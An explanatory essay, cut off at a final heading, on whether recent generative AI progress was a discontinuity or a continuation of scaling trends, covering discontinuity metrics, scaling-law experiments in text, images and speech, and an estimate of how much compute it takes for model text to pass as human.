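# Generative AI's Recent Progress: Discontinuity or Continuation of Scaling Trends

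## What the dispute is about and how a discontinuity is measured

Generative artificial intelligence models learn from examples of text, images or sound and produce new examples of the same kind. Since about 2020 their output has gone from recognisably mechanical to something that people often cannot tell from human work, and observers disagree about how to describe the change. Some think computing power, data and algorithms together crossed a threshold beyond which developers could imitate human output by brute force, without any theory of how people write or compose. Others think progress followed smooth trends that a forecaster could have extended. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what counts as a jump.

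### Landmark systems since 2020

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of internet text, yet it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational descendant of GPT-3, to the public in November 2022. In September 2024 it released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that by 2026 AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, when four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line of it.

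Image generators came slightly later. OpenAI's DALL·E generated images from written captions in January 2021, and DALL·E 2 did so far more convincingly in April 2022. Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run at home, followed that August. In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation within conversations to GPT-4o, its general-purpose model.

The early landmark in music was OpenAI's Jukebox, which came out a few weeks before GPT-3 and generated raw audio, including singing. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay prompted by GPT-3, praises Jukebox's realistic voices and instruments and notes how little attention it received. By spring 2024, Suno and Udio could generate a complete song with sung lyrics from a one-line description. In speech, Microsoft's VALL-E could imitate a voice not in its training data from a three-second recording in January 2023. In May 2024,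 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o holding a spoken conversation, replying in about a third of a second on average.

### How a generative model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks, all from a fixed list of usually tens of thousands. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. During training, a program gives the model a passage, looks up the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed, and adjusts each parameter slightly to raise that probability. The program repeats this over billions of tokens. To generate text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

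The same scheme works for sound once it is converted into tokens, as Jukebox did with recorded music. Many image generators use a different kind of prediction, called diffusion. Developers add random noise to pictures and train the model to predict the noise. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and uses the model's predictions to remove it step by step.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens of a text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The units are nats per token, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. A probability of one in ten gives 2.3, and guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives 10.8. No model can reach zero, because many different words could often reasonably come next. The amount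 by which a model's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss is called the reducible loss, and it is an estimate of how far the model still is from the true pattern of the data.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows with the number of parameters and training tokens. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. Branwen puts the cost at around $5 million and points out that the compute was only twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a program that played the board game Go.

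### The two positions

Branwen holds something close to the threshold view. The essay argues that simple networks acquire abilities when they and their training data become large enough, and that a problem that is hopeless at small scale may suddenly become easy at a large one. In its arithmetic example, a small model does best by memorising a few sums, but no table of sums can cover all those in an internet-sized collection of text, so at some scale the most efficient way to predict the next digit is to do the addition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, defends a related idea in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky grants that some measure of any technology will always look continuous, but replies that its effects may jump anyway. He remarks that many abilities seemed to appear at once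 between GPT-2 and GPT-3, though his main concern is with far more powerful systems.

Christiano takes the smooth-trend side. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model. Yudkowsky thought it had popped into existence in a day at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that it was a radically better demonstration than anything before it, but thought it was still close to useless and expected it to become useful gradually, with each doubling of scale or year of research. Amodei also takes the smooth-trend side. He describes capability as rising exponentially with computing power, and cites more than a decade of evidence for the scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, takes the same side more cautiously. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous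 progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to expect a large jump on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), but leaves the question open.

Both sides agree that loss fell smoothly. Branwen had expected returns to scale to be fading by 100 billion parameters, and reports with surprise that GPT-3's loss kept falling as OpenAI's researchers had forecast. The two sides disagree about whether the things people care about improve as smoothly as loss does, and whether anyone could have predicted how low the loss had to go before a model's prose would pass for human.

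### Four things people call a jump

A discontinuity, in the strict sense, is a step on the graph. Points follow a rising line until one is well above it, and later points continue from the new level, perhaps at the old slope.

An acceleration is a bend in the trend line, after which scores rise faster. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of language models into a single scale. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since the first reasoning models. At those rates, the best score would be 8 points above the old trend one year after the bend and 16 points above it after two, even if no single release stood out. A step and a bend can also occur together. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found that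 two separate lines best fitted three of four measures, with the reasoning models both starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

A quantity can cross a threshold that matters to somebody without a step or a bend in its own trend. The sudden change then appears in a different measure, such as sales or the share of people deceived. In *Gradually, then Suddenly*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, gives the example of digital cameras, which stayed a niche product until their resolution roughly matched that of a Polaroid and then dominated the market within a couple of years. Mollick also gave four successive versions of the image generator Midjourney the same request, for a fashion shoot inspired by Van Gogh. The first result was laughable and the second was a passable illustration. The third, six months later, looked like a retouched photograph, and the fourth, six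 months after that, was hard to tell from a real one. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 yields a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate of progress, transforms society.

A threshold can be a change in how a system behaves or only in how observers perceive it. Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron releases on average 0.999 further neutrons but grows without limit at 1.001, so a tiny change in the input produces a different kind of behaviour. An image generator need not undergo any such change when its pictures start to pass for photographs. Its errors can keep shrinking as before until viewers stop noticing them.

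The remaining case is a jump in inputs, above all in spending. This too looks like a step when progress is plotted by date, but the step may vanish when progress is plotted against money or computing power. GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, so it stands out on a chart of model size by year, but on a chart of loss against compute it falls on the trend line of smaller models. Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss whether Go programs also improved suddenly because of a jump in inputs, with DeepMind putting a large team on a problem that others had worked on with far fewer resources. Christiano thinks such gains are easy to get in a neglected field and hard to get in one where competitors already spend all they can. If he is right, one spending jump is little evidence of whether another will come, though the first will still have surprised anyone who did not know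 the budget.

### Putting a number on it

AI Impacts has the most explicit method for measuring a discontinuity, and applied it to 38 historical trends that it had picked as likely to contain one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines the term as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect, and states the size in years: how much earlier the progress came than the old trend would have delivered it. As a formula:

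size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose an index has been rising by 6 points a year, and a model released six months after the last record beats it by 9 points. At the old rate, a gain of 9 points would have taken a year and a half. It took half a year, so the discontinuity is one year. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a larger example, in which a quantity that had grown by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in 5, or a discontinuity of 95 years.

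AI Impacts reports only jumps of at least ten years, and calls those of a hundred years or more "large". It separately labels a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point clearly departed from a well-established trend. The ten-year threshold is demanding for generative AI, since less than ten years have passed since GPT-3. A model could arrive three years ahead of the trend and surprise its users, yet still fall short of the threshold.

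Several other conventions affect the verdict. If a field stalls for decades and then returns to its old trend in one jump, the formula gives a discontinuity of zero years. If the earlier trend was nearly flat, a modest gain counts as many years of progress. The same 9 points on an index that had been rising by 0.6 a year would count as 14.5 years. After two surprising points in a row, AI Impacts generally starts a new, faster trend at the third, so a lasting acceleration soon stops counting as a discontinuity. It also excludes firsts, because even a trivial one, such as the first scooter of a given make, takes a count from zero to one and would register as infinitely many years of progress. This rule may seem to exclude remarkable achievements, such as the first machine to write a passable sonnet. AI Impacts answers that an important first should also show up in some broader measure that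 people were already improving by other means.

The choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis can matter more than any of this. A quantity might be 100, 200, 400 and 800 in successive years and then 6,400 in the next. If the first four values are treated as a straight line, the average rise is 233 a year, so the last step of 5,600 is 24 years of progress in one, a discontinuity of 23 years. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the first four values form a straight line of one doubling a year. The last step is three doublings, so the discontinuity is only two years. Real cases can be just as sensitive to the assumed curve. The *Great Eastern*, a gigantic British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but AI Impacts puts it only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than any exponential.

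The measured size of a jump also depends on what is plotted. Converting the jump into years corrects for the choice of units, since multiplying every score by ten leaves the answer unchanged. It does not correct for a scale on which one point represents more progress in some places than in others, and most AI tests probably have such a scale. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A rise of 20 percentage points might reflect a real advance in mathematical ability, or it might mean that a model has picked up one missing skill that 60 similar problems required.

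Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, illustrates the point with two popular graphs. The ECI looks like a gently rising line, while the graph of time horizons rises exponentially. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Lewis argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. At a 50% success rate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that version change was a bigger advance than everything from the dawn of computing to Opus 4.5, but on a logarithmic axis it was about 1.3 doublings. Lewis finds the reading in minutes absurd, but knows of no measurement that would establish the right one.

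When Christiano proposed comparing the rate of AI progress from year to year, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires, or how good the output is for a fixed budget. Loss is another candidate, and it is less arbitrary than most test scores because its units come from probability theory and don't depend on which questions someone chose. But Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which is only loosely related to intelligence, since someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent. Branwen encountered the same gap between measurements and abilities in 2020, when GPT-3's scores on standard language tests gave no reason to expect its jokes and poems.

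## Training experiments in text, images, music and speech

Loss may be a poor guide to the quality of a model's jokes and poems, but researchers can measure it precisely, and have done so in hundreds of controlled training runs. In a typical experiment, they train a series of models, from tiny to moderately large, with the same architecture, kind of data and training procedure. They plot each model's final loss against its size, data or compute, fit a curve through the points and extend the curve to larger scales. Then they train a larger model and compare its loss with the forecast. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss this way before it finished training the model.

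The curve is usually a power law with a constant added:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is the quantity the researchers vary, either the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D or the training compute C. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large x became. The second term is the reducible loss, which equals one nat when x = x₀, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as x grows. Multiplying x by ten always multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−α. The reducible loss is therefore a straight line on a log-log plot, and a discontinuity would appear as a break in that line.

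### One formula for text, images and video

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, showed that the formula holds well outside text. The team, at OpenAI, used the Transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, for every medium and changed little except its proportions. They turned each picture into a sequence of tokens, one for the red, green and blue value of every pixel, so that a picture of 32×32 pixels became 3,072 tokens. They compressed short video clips into 4,096 tokens each. They also trained models on captioned images and on computer-generated mathematics problems, and took the language results from GPT-3 and its smaller siblings. The exponents for compute imply very different prices for progress:

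| Data | Exponent α for compute | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.19 | about 40 times |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.16 | about 75 times |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.10 | about 1,000 times |
| Video | 0.14 | about 140 times |
| Language | 0.048 (full loss) | about 1.9 million times, to halve the full loss |

The language figure is not comparable with the others. The team found no sign of a floor in the loss, even with GPT-3's results, so they fitted the power law to the whole loss, including any part that no model could remove. This makes improvement on text look slower than it is.

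The best model size for a given compute budget also followed a power law, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 in every medium (the range was 0.64 to 0.75). This meant that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on about twice as much data. The researchers were surprised that the rule was so similar for text and images.

Henighan and colleagues also argued that the reducible loss can be treated as the model's distance from the true distribution of the data. Any model's expected loss is the data's entropy (its built-in randomness) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of that distance. If an unlimited model could learn the data perfectly, the floor is the entropy and the reducible loss is the divergence. As a check, the team estimated the floor for 16×16 images in two ways, and got 2,013 nats per image from the trend in data and 2,023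 from the trend in compute.

On this reading, models with a billion parameters were almost perfect at 8×8 pixels, within a few nats per image. Getting within one nat at that size takes about 1,900 petaflop/s-days of compute, half of what GPT-3 used. At 32×32 pixels, the fitted trend gives 2.7 × 10^26 petaflop/s-days. Developers have since built generators whose much larger pictures pass for photographs, so a model can evidently be far from perfect and still deceive a viewer.

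Two of the team's other results suggest that loss tracks useful abilities. When they retrained their image models to classify pictures, the error rate kept falling as a power law of model size, even where the original loss had nearly flattened out. On mathematics problems harder than any in the training data, models of different sizes did about equally well if their training losses were equal.

A smooth average can hide uneven trends. The OpenAI team checked for this by tracking a thousand individual test images, and found that essentially every one had its own smooth curve. Text seems less uniform. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 language models and found that different groups of text followed different trends, even though the overall trend was clean.

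The team noted that the 2020 curves could not all continue indefinitely. If extended far enough, the compute trend predicts a lower loss than the data trend allows, so at least one must bend before they cross.

### Chinchilla and its refit

The rule for model size was the first part of this picture to change. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula with separate terms for model and data:

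L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The published constants were

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model only by using fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways, and each time concluded that parameters and tokens should both grow roughly as the square root of compute. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and had a lower loss on every part of a large and varied collection of text. The researchers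 warned that because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data, its training data might have included more of the test text. But it also scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%.

Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published formula did not fit the published data. The team, from Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the position and colour of each dot in one of DeepMind's graphs, and fitted the formula again:

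L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Rounding caused some of the error, since cutting an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 matters when D is a hundred billion. One of the original researchers confirmed that the rest came from a setting that made DeepMind's fitting program stop too early. The same fault made the error bars so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The original formula gave an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with DeepMind's other two methods. The refitted formula gives about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla, so the practical advice did not change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio also stays nearly constant as budgets grow because the two exponents are nearly equal.

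The estimate of the irreducible loss, E, is less certain. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the original formula (with unrounded constants) gives a loss of 1.92 and the refit gives 1.97, a difference of under 3%. But the reducible part, which is how far the model still is from the true pattern of language, is 0.23 nats by the original formula and 0.16 by the refit. The estimate of this gap depends heavily on the fitted value of E.

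The refit also allows a fairer comparison with images. If a developer splits compute optimally, both penalties shrink as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is about −0.18. Ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and about 50 times the compute halves it. Once the floor is subtracted, the loss on text falls about as fast with compute as the loss on the smallest images did in 2020.

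### How well the curves extrapolate

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula matches DeepMind's data well when fitted to all of it. The formula did worse when the researchers fitted it only to runs that used less compute and tested it on runs that used more, up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The error grew as they widened this gap.

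*Skaling* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula, when fitted to a full grid of training runs, was off by 0.8% within the range of the fit and by 2.5% on the most distant runs. With a sparser set of runs, the error on distant runs rose to almost 10%, but a newer formula that links the model and data terms reduced it to 1.6%. Even a 2.5% error is not negligible, because at a loss of 2 it equals 0.05 nats, a third of the Chinchilla model's reducible loss by the refitted formula.

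Delphi, a suite of 88 language-model runs with a common recipe, allows a longer extrapolation. *Meta Models* (2026) uses the 81 smaller runs to predict the loss of the seven larger ones, the largest with 333 times more compute than any of the 81. A plain Chinchilla fit missed by 0.149 nats on average, while the Delphi team's earlier forecast missed by only 0.018. Loss therefore kept falling predictably over a very large range of compute, but applying the standard formula mechanically would have given badly wrong predictions of its level.

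Forecasting the compute needed to reach a given loss is even harder, because the curve is so flat that a small error in loss becomes a large error in compute. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for alternative curves that fitted at least as well as the standard one. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the estimates of the compute needed for the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Better curve-fitting software would remove only some of this ambiguity. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. If compute were growing tenfold every two years, a factor of 146 would mean more than four years of uncertainty about when a model would reach the target loss.

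Some evidence also suggests that loss in very large models falls more slowly than the power law predicts. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* They split the loss into one part that depends only on where the correct token ranks among the model's guesses and two parts that depend on how the model spreads its probabilities. Across 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size, only the rank part followed a robust power law, and its share of the loss shrank as models grew. The improvement in fit was modest, though. On Wikipedia text, with all the models pooled, the power law explained 86% of the variation in the rank part and 84% in the ordinary loss. A slowdown of this kind would be a gradual shortfall from the predicted gains, not a sudden improvement.

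### Image generators

The OpenAI results may not apply to today's image generators, because the images of 2020 were tiny and most generators now use diffusion. A diffusion model's loss is a weighted average of the squared error in its predictions of the noise in a picture. The weighting differs between developers, and the loss is not measured in nats. *Chimera* (2026), a study of image and video generators, still argues that loss is a better measure than the usual quality scores. The best known of these is FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of a batch of generated pictures with those of real ones. Unlike the loss, FID changes with the sampling method and with adjustments made after training. It can also be well above zero when both batches are real. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) reports a score of 5.33 between two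 separate batches of 8,192 real photographs from the ImageNet collection.

Diffusion loss does fall smoothly. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) fits a power law above a non-zero floor to models with between 120 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The exponent for compute is only 0.014, so ten times the compute removes about 3% of the reducible loss. *Know, then Draw* (2026) uses the Chinchilla form for eight models that generate pixels directly:

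L = 0.0788 + 0.0133 (N/10^8)^−0.345 + 0.0079 (D/10^10)^−0.863

With 100 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, the loss is 0.100, of which nearly four-fifths is irreducible. Increasing both tenfold, which takes a hundred times the compute, lowers the loss to 0.086 and removes two-thirds of the reducible part. This decline is far faster than in the 2025 result, so no single exponent applies to images. The difference is presumably in large part because the two studies define the loss differently.

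The floor can evidently include the limitations of a training method as well as the randomness of the data. The eight models in *Know, then Draw* were trained from scratch. When the researchers instead added diffusion training after an earlier stage of training, the fitted floor dropped from 0.0788 to 0.0701.

There is less evidence for images than for text. According to *Abra* (2026), only one earlier study had worked out scaling laws for generating pictures from captions, and *Abra* uses about ten times as much compute as that study. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws* uses one formula to describe its measurements on four image collections.

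### Speech and music

Speech is the best test of whether smooth scaling curves mean similar progress across media, because the same sentences exist as text and as sound. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained more than 50 models on audio alone. The loss followed a power law, as in text. They then tested what the models had learned about language. One test measured whether a model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical version of a spoken sentence than to an ungrammatical one. Two others measured whether it could choose the right ending for a short story.

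On all three tests, scores rose as a power of compute, but the exponents were much smaller than for comparable text models: 0.021 against 0.066 for grammar, and 0.017 against 0.046 for the harder story test. Cuervo and Marxer summarise this as language ability growing up to three orders of magnitude more slowly. A speech model needs about a 1,400-fold increase in compute to match the improvement in grammar that a text model gets from a tenfold increase. On the easier story test, where the wrong ending comes from an unrelated story, it needs about a 36-fold increase. The gap may be exaggerated because Cuervo and Marxer used the same training settings for every compute budget, which tends to hold larger models back.

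Speech is difficult to model partly because each audio token carries less linguistic information than a text token. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, used 100 tokens for each second of speech, while a transcript needs about four. They trained 64 models on a mixture of speech, transcripts and other text, and found that as training compute (C) increases, the best amount of data grows as C^0.58 and the best model size as C^0.37. The Chinchilla paper had estimated both exponents at about 0.5 for text.

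They then trained four larger runs, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and skills improved at different rates as the loss fell. Speech transcription errors dropped from 28.1% to 5.0% of words, with signs of diminishing returns. Scores on a test of acoustic details barely changed, from 70.0% to 70.4%. Scores on a written test of everyday knowledge rose from 28.7% to 52.6%, faster than the smaller models had suggested. Recognition of grammatical speech rose only from 50.1% to 52.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

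In *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues at Apple (2026) found a still sharper split between measures. They trained diffusion models that take ten seconds of conversation as input and generate the next thirty. Validation loss followed a scaling law, as did a measure that compares the sequences of speech sounds in generated and real recordings. But automatic estimates of audio quality quickly rose to the level of real recordings and stayed there. These estimates agree poorly with human ratings, so they are weak evidence that listeners couldn't tell the generated speech from real recordings. They do suggest that making speech sound like a recording of a person takes much less compute than making it coherent.

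The Apple team then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on tens of millions of hours of conversation. It produced expressive speech with several speakers and in several languages, but still could not stay coherent for long. Its loss was 0.0047, below the floor of 0.0055 that the team had estimated from the smaller models. That floor no longer applied because the team had changed the design, giving the model a longer stretch of preceding audio and the output of a separate speech-recognition network.

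None of these experiments trained models on music. Henighan and colleagues used techniques from Jukebox, OpenAI's music generator, to compress their video, and the two 2026 audio studies trained on speech. Jukebox learned by predicting the next token, so its loss very likely follows some power law. But the exponent for speech is not a reliable estimate of the one for music, since even the 8×8 and 32×32 versions of the same photographs had exponents that differed by a factor of two.

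### Why loss might follow a power law

For years the power laws were observations without an accepted explanation. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text.

The first is how much preceding text reduces uncertainty about the next token. Cagnetta and colleagues find that the gap between this uncertainty and its floor shrinks as n^−γ, where n is the number of preceding tokens. The second is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n places apart, it falls as n^−β.

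A model has to detect these correlations in a finite sample. With P training tokens, chance alone produces spurious correlations of a size proportional to 1/√P. A real correlation at distance n stands out from the noise only if n^−β is larger than that, so the furthest distance at which the model can learn anything grows as P^(1/2β). Putting that distance into the rule for uncertainty gives a reducible loss proportional to

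P^(−γ/2β)

On this account, more data mainly lets a model use words further back in the text. For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the researchers measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. These values imply that ten times the data extends the usable context by a factor of about 3.7, and they give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed, within the margins of error, with the loss curves of models the team trained from scratch.

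This is an advance on fitting curves after the fact, but it explains only a small part of what needs explaining. It covers the case where data is the bottleneck and does not explain the exponents for model size and compute. It also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, which the researchers expect to be false of simpler kinds of network. They used trained models to estimate γ, because nobody can count all possible contexts directly. Their tests involved a usable context of a few tens of tokens, while commercial models read hundreds of thousands.

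Another theory ties the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data varies, with more dimensions meaning slower progress. That would at least be consistent with the lower exponents for larger images. Eric Michaud and colleagues instead suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, some needed constantly and others hardly ever. A model might learn each piece abruptly, but if the pieces' frequencies follow a power law, the average loss would still fall smoothly. Cagnetta and colleagues also mention experiments in which a power law appeared although the artificial data had no such structure, so more than one mechanism may well produce the same curve.

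### What a smooth curve leaves open

None of these curves plots loss by date, so a sudden jump in spending would not be visible on them. At the text exponent of 0.18, developers who doubled their compute every year would cut the reducible loss by about 12% a year, while a developer who used a hundred times more compute than anyone before would cut it by 56% in a single release.

The researchers also hold the method fixed within each experiment, whereas developers change their methods over the years. DeepMind improved on Gopher with no extra compute by changing the balance of parameters and data, and Apple got below its own estimated floor by redesigning the model. Successive record-breaking systems therefore move between scaling curves as well as along them. Scaling laws give no reason to expect the moves between curves to be small or evenly spaced.

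Finally, loss is an average over every token, and users care about some tokens much more than others. Suppose one token in ten thousand is a digit in the answer to a sum, and a model suddenly goes from guessing these digits at random to getting them all right. Its loss on those tokens drops from 2.3 nats to zero, but its average loss drops by only 0.00023 nats, far too little to notice on any of these graphs.

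## How much computing power it takes to imitate people

A scaling curve shows how far a given amount of computing power reduces a model's loss, but not how low the loss must go before readers mistake the output for human work. Two researchers at Epoch AI have proposed a way to calculate that level, building on an older argument that brute force is enough to copy what people do.

### The case for brute force

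In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton looked back on 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power are the most effective in the long run. In chess, programs designed to encode a player's understanding lost to programs that used deep search on special hardware. A similar shift happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition and computer vision, programs built around phonemes or edges lost to statistical ones that used far more computation. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling price of computation. He argues that built-in knowledge helps for about as long as a research project lasts, and then hinders further progress.

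Applied to writing, the argument is that a general learning method imitates people more closely as compute and data grow, even if nobody understands how people write. Human writing follows a probability distribution, meaning that some continuations of a text are more likely than others. Nobody can specify this distribution, but the internet contains an enormous sample of it, and the method gets closer to the distribution by learning from more of that sample with more compute. The imitation doesn't have to be perfect, because a reader has only a limited amount of text in which to find a flaw.

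The scaling experiments support the claim that models get steadily closer to imitating people. Sutton's examples support the idea of imitation less well, because the chess and Go programs had to beat an opponent and didn't need to play like people.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* adds a reason to think that a model that imitates people more closely is also more capable. Branwen describes what a model has to learn as its loss falls. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs cuts that to about 5, learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together brings it below 3. Sentences start to make sense at about 2 bits, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines. The remaining errors are rare but glaring. Choosing "he" or "she" at random for a woman called Janelle adds less than 0.02 bits per character to the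 loss, and forgetting that someone in a story has died adds far less than that. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits, and argues that the last few tenths of a bit require most of what we call intelligence.

Before GPT-3, Branwen found this argument logically sound but unconvincing. A model might need more text than exists before such rare mistakes affected its training, or it might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 largely removed these doubts, but Branwen still knew of nobody who could predict what the next fall in loss would bring.

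### The judge as a statistical test

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, offer a partial answer, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge starts with even odds and updates them at every token. If the next token is one that a person would write with 3% probability and the model with 1%, the odds that a person wrote the text triple. The judge stops once the odds favor one answer strongly enough.

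An ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities exactly. When the text is human, the logarithm of this judge's odds rises at each token, on average, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model. If the fitted floor of the scaling law is the true entropy of text, this divergence is the reducible loss. So

tokens needed ≈ ln(odds required) ÷ reducible loss

The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so a model with a reducible loss of 0.1 nats per token can produce about 30 tokens, a sentence or two, before an ideal judge reaches odds of 20 to 1. At 0.05 nats, it can produce about 60. The 30-token estimate falls to 27 after allowing for fluctuations in the evidence, which sometimes lead the judge to stop at the wrong verdict.

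Doubling the length of text therefore requires halving the reducible loss. Halving the loss takes about 90 times the compute with the original Chinchilla exponents, or about 50 times with the refitted ones. Developers have been increasing the compute of their largest training runs four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a 90-fold increase takes about three years and a 50-fold increase about two and a half.

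People are worse judges than this. Barnett and Besiroglu suppose that a person picks up only a constant fraction of the available clues, and so needs proportionally more text. The table assumes that a person notices one clue in ten and that the reducible loss halves every three years. The last column gives the share of 400-token passages this person would label correctly if the evidence consists of many small clues and people wrote half the passages.

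| Year | Reducible loss (nats per token) | Tokens an ideal judge needs | Tokens a person needs | Person's accuracy on 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 30 | 300 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 60 | 600 | 84% |
| 6 | 0.025 | 120 | 1,200 | 76% |
| 9 | 0.0125 | 240 | 2,400 | 69% |

The loss stays on its trend throughout, but a 1,000-token article that is long enough for this person to identify with confidence in the third year is too short by the sixth. The model therefore produces a threshold without a discontinuity. The threshold comes years earlier for short messages than for long documents. It is also fairly gradual, since accuracy on a 400-token passage takes nine years to fall from 92% to 69%. If the public experienced something more sudden, the formula alone does not explain it.

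The formula also has a technical weakness, because loss describes only how quickly the judge recognises human text as human. How quickly the judge recognises machine text depends on the divergence in the opposite direction, which training does not measure. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) treats the two divergences as equal once a model is good enough, but they can differ. Suppose a model is perfect except that one token in a hundred is something no person would ever write. Its reducible loss is only 0.01 nats, so an ideal judge needs about 300 tokens of human text to reach odds of 20 to 1. The same judge needs only 100 tokens of the model's text, on average, to identify it as machine-made.

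### Whether the floor is the entropy of text

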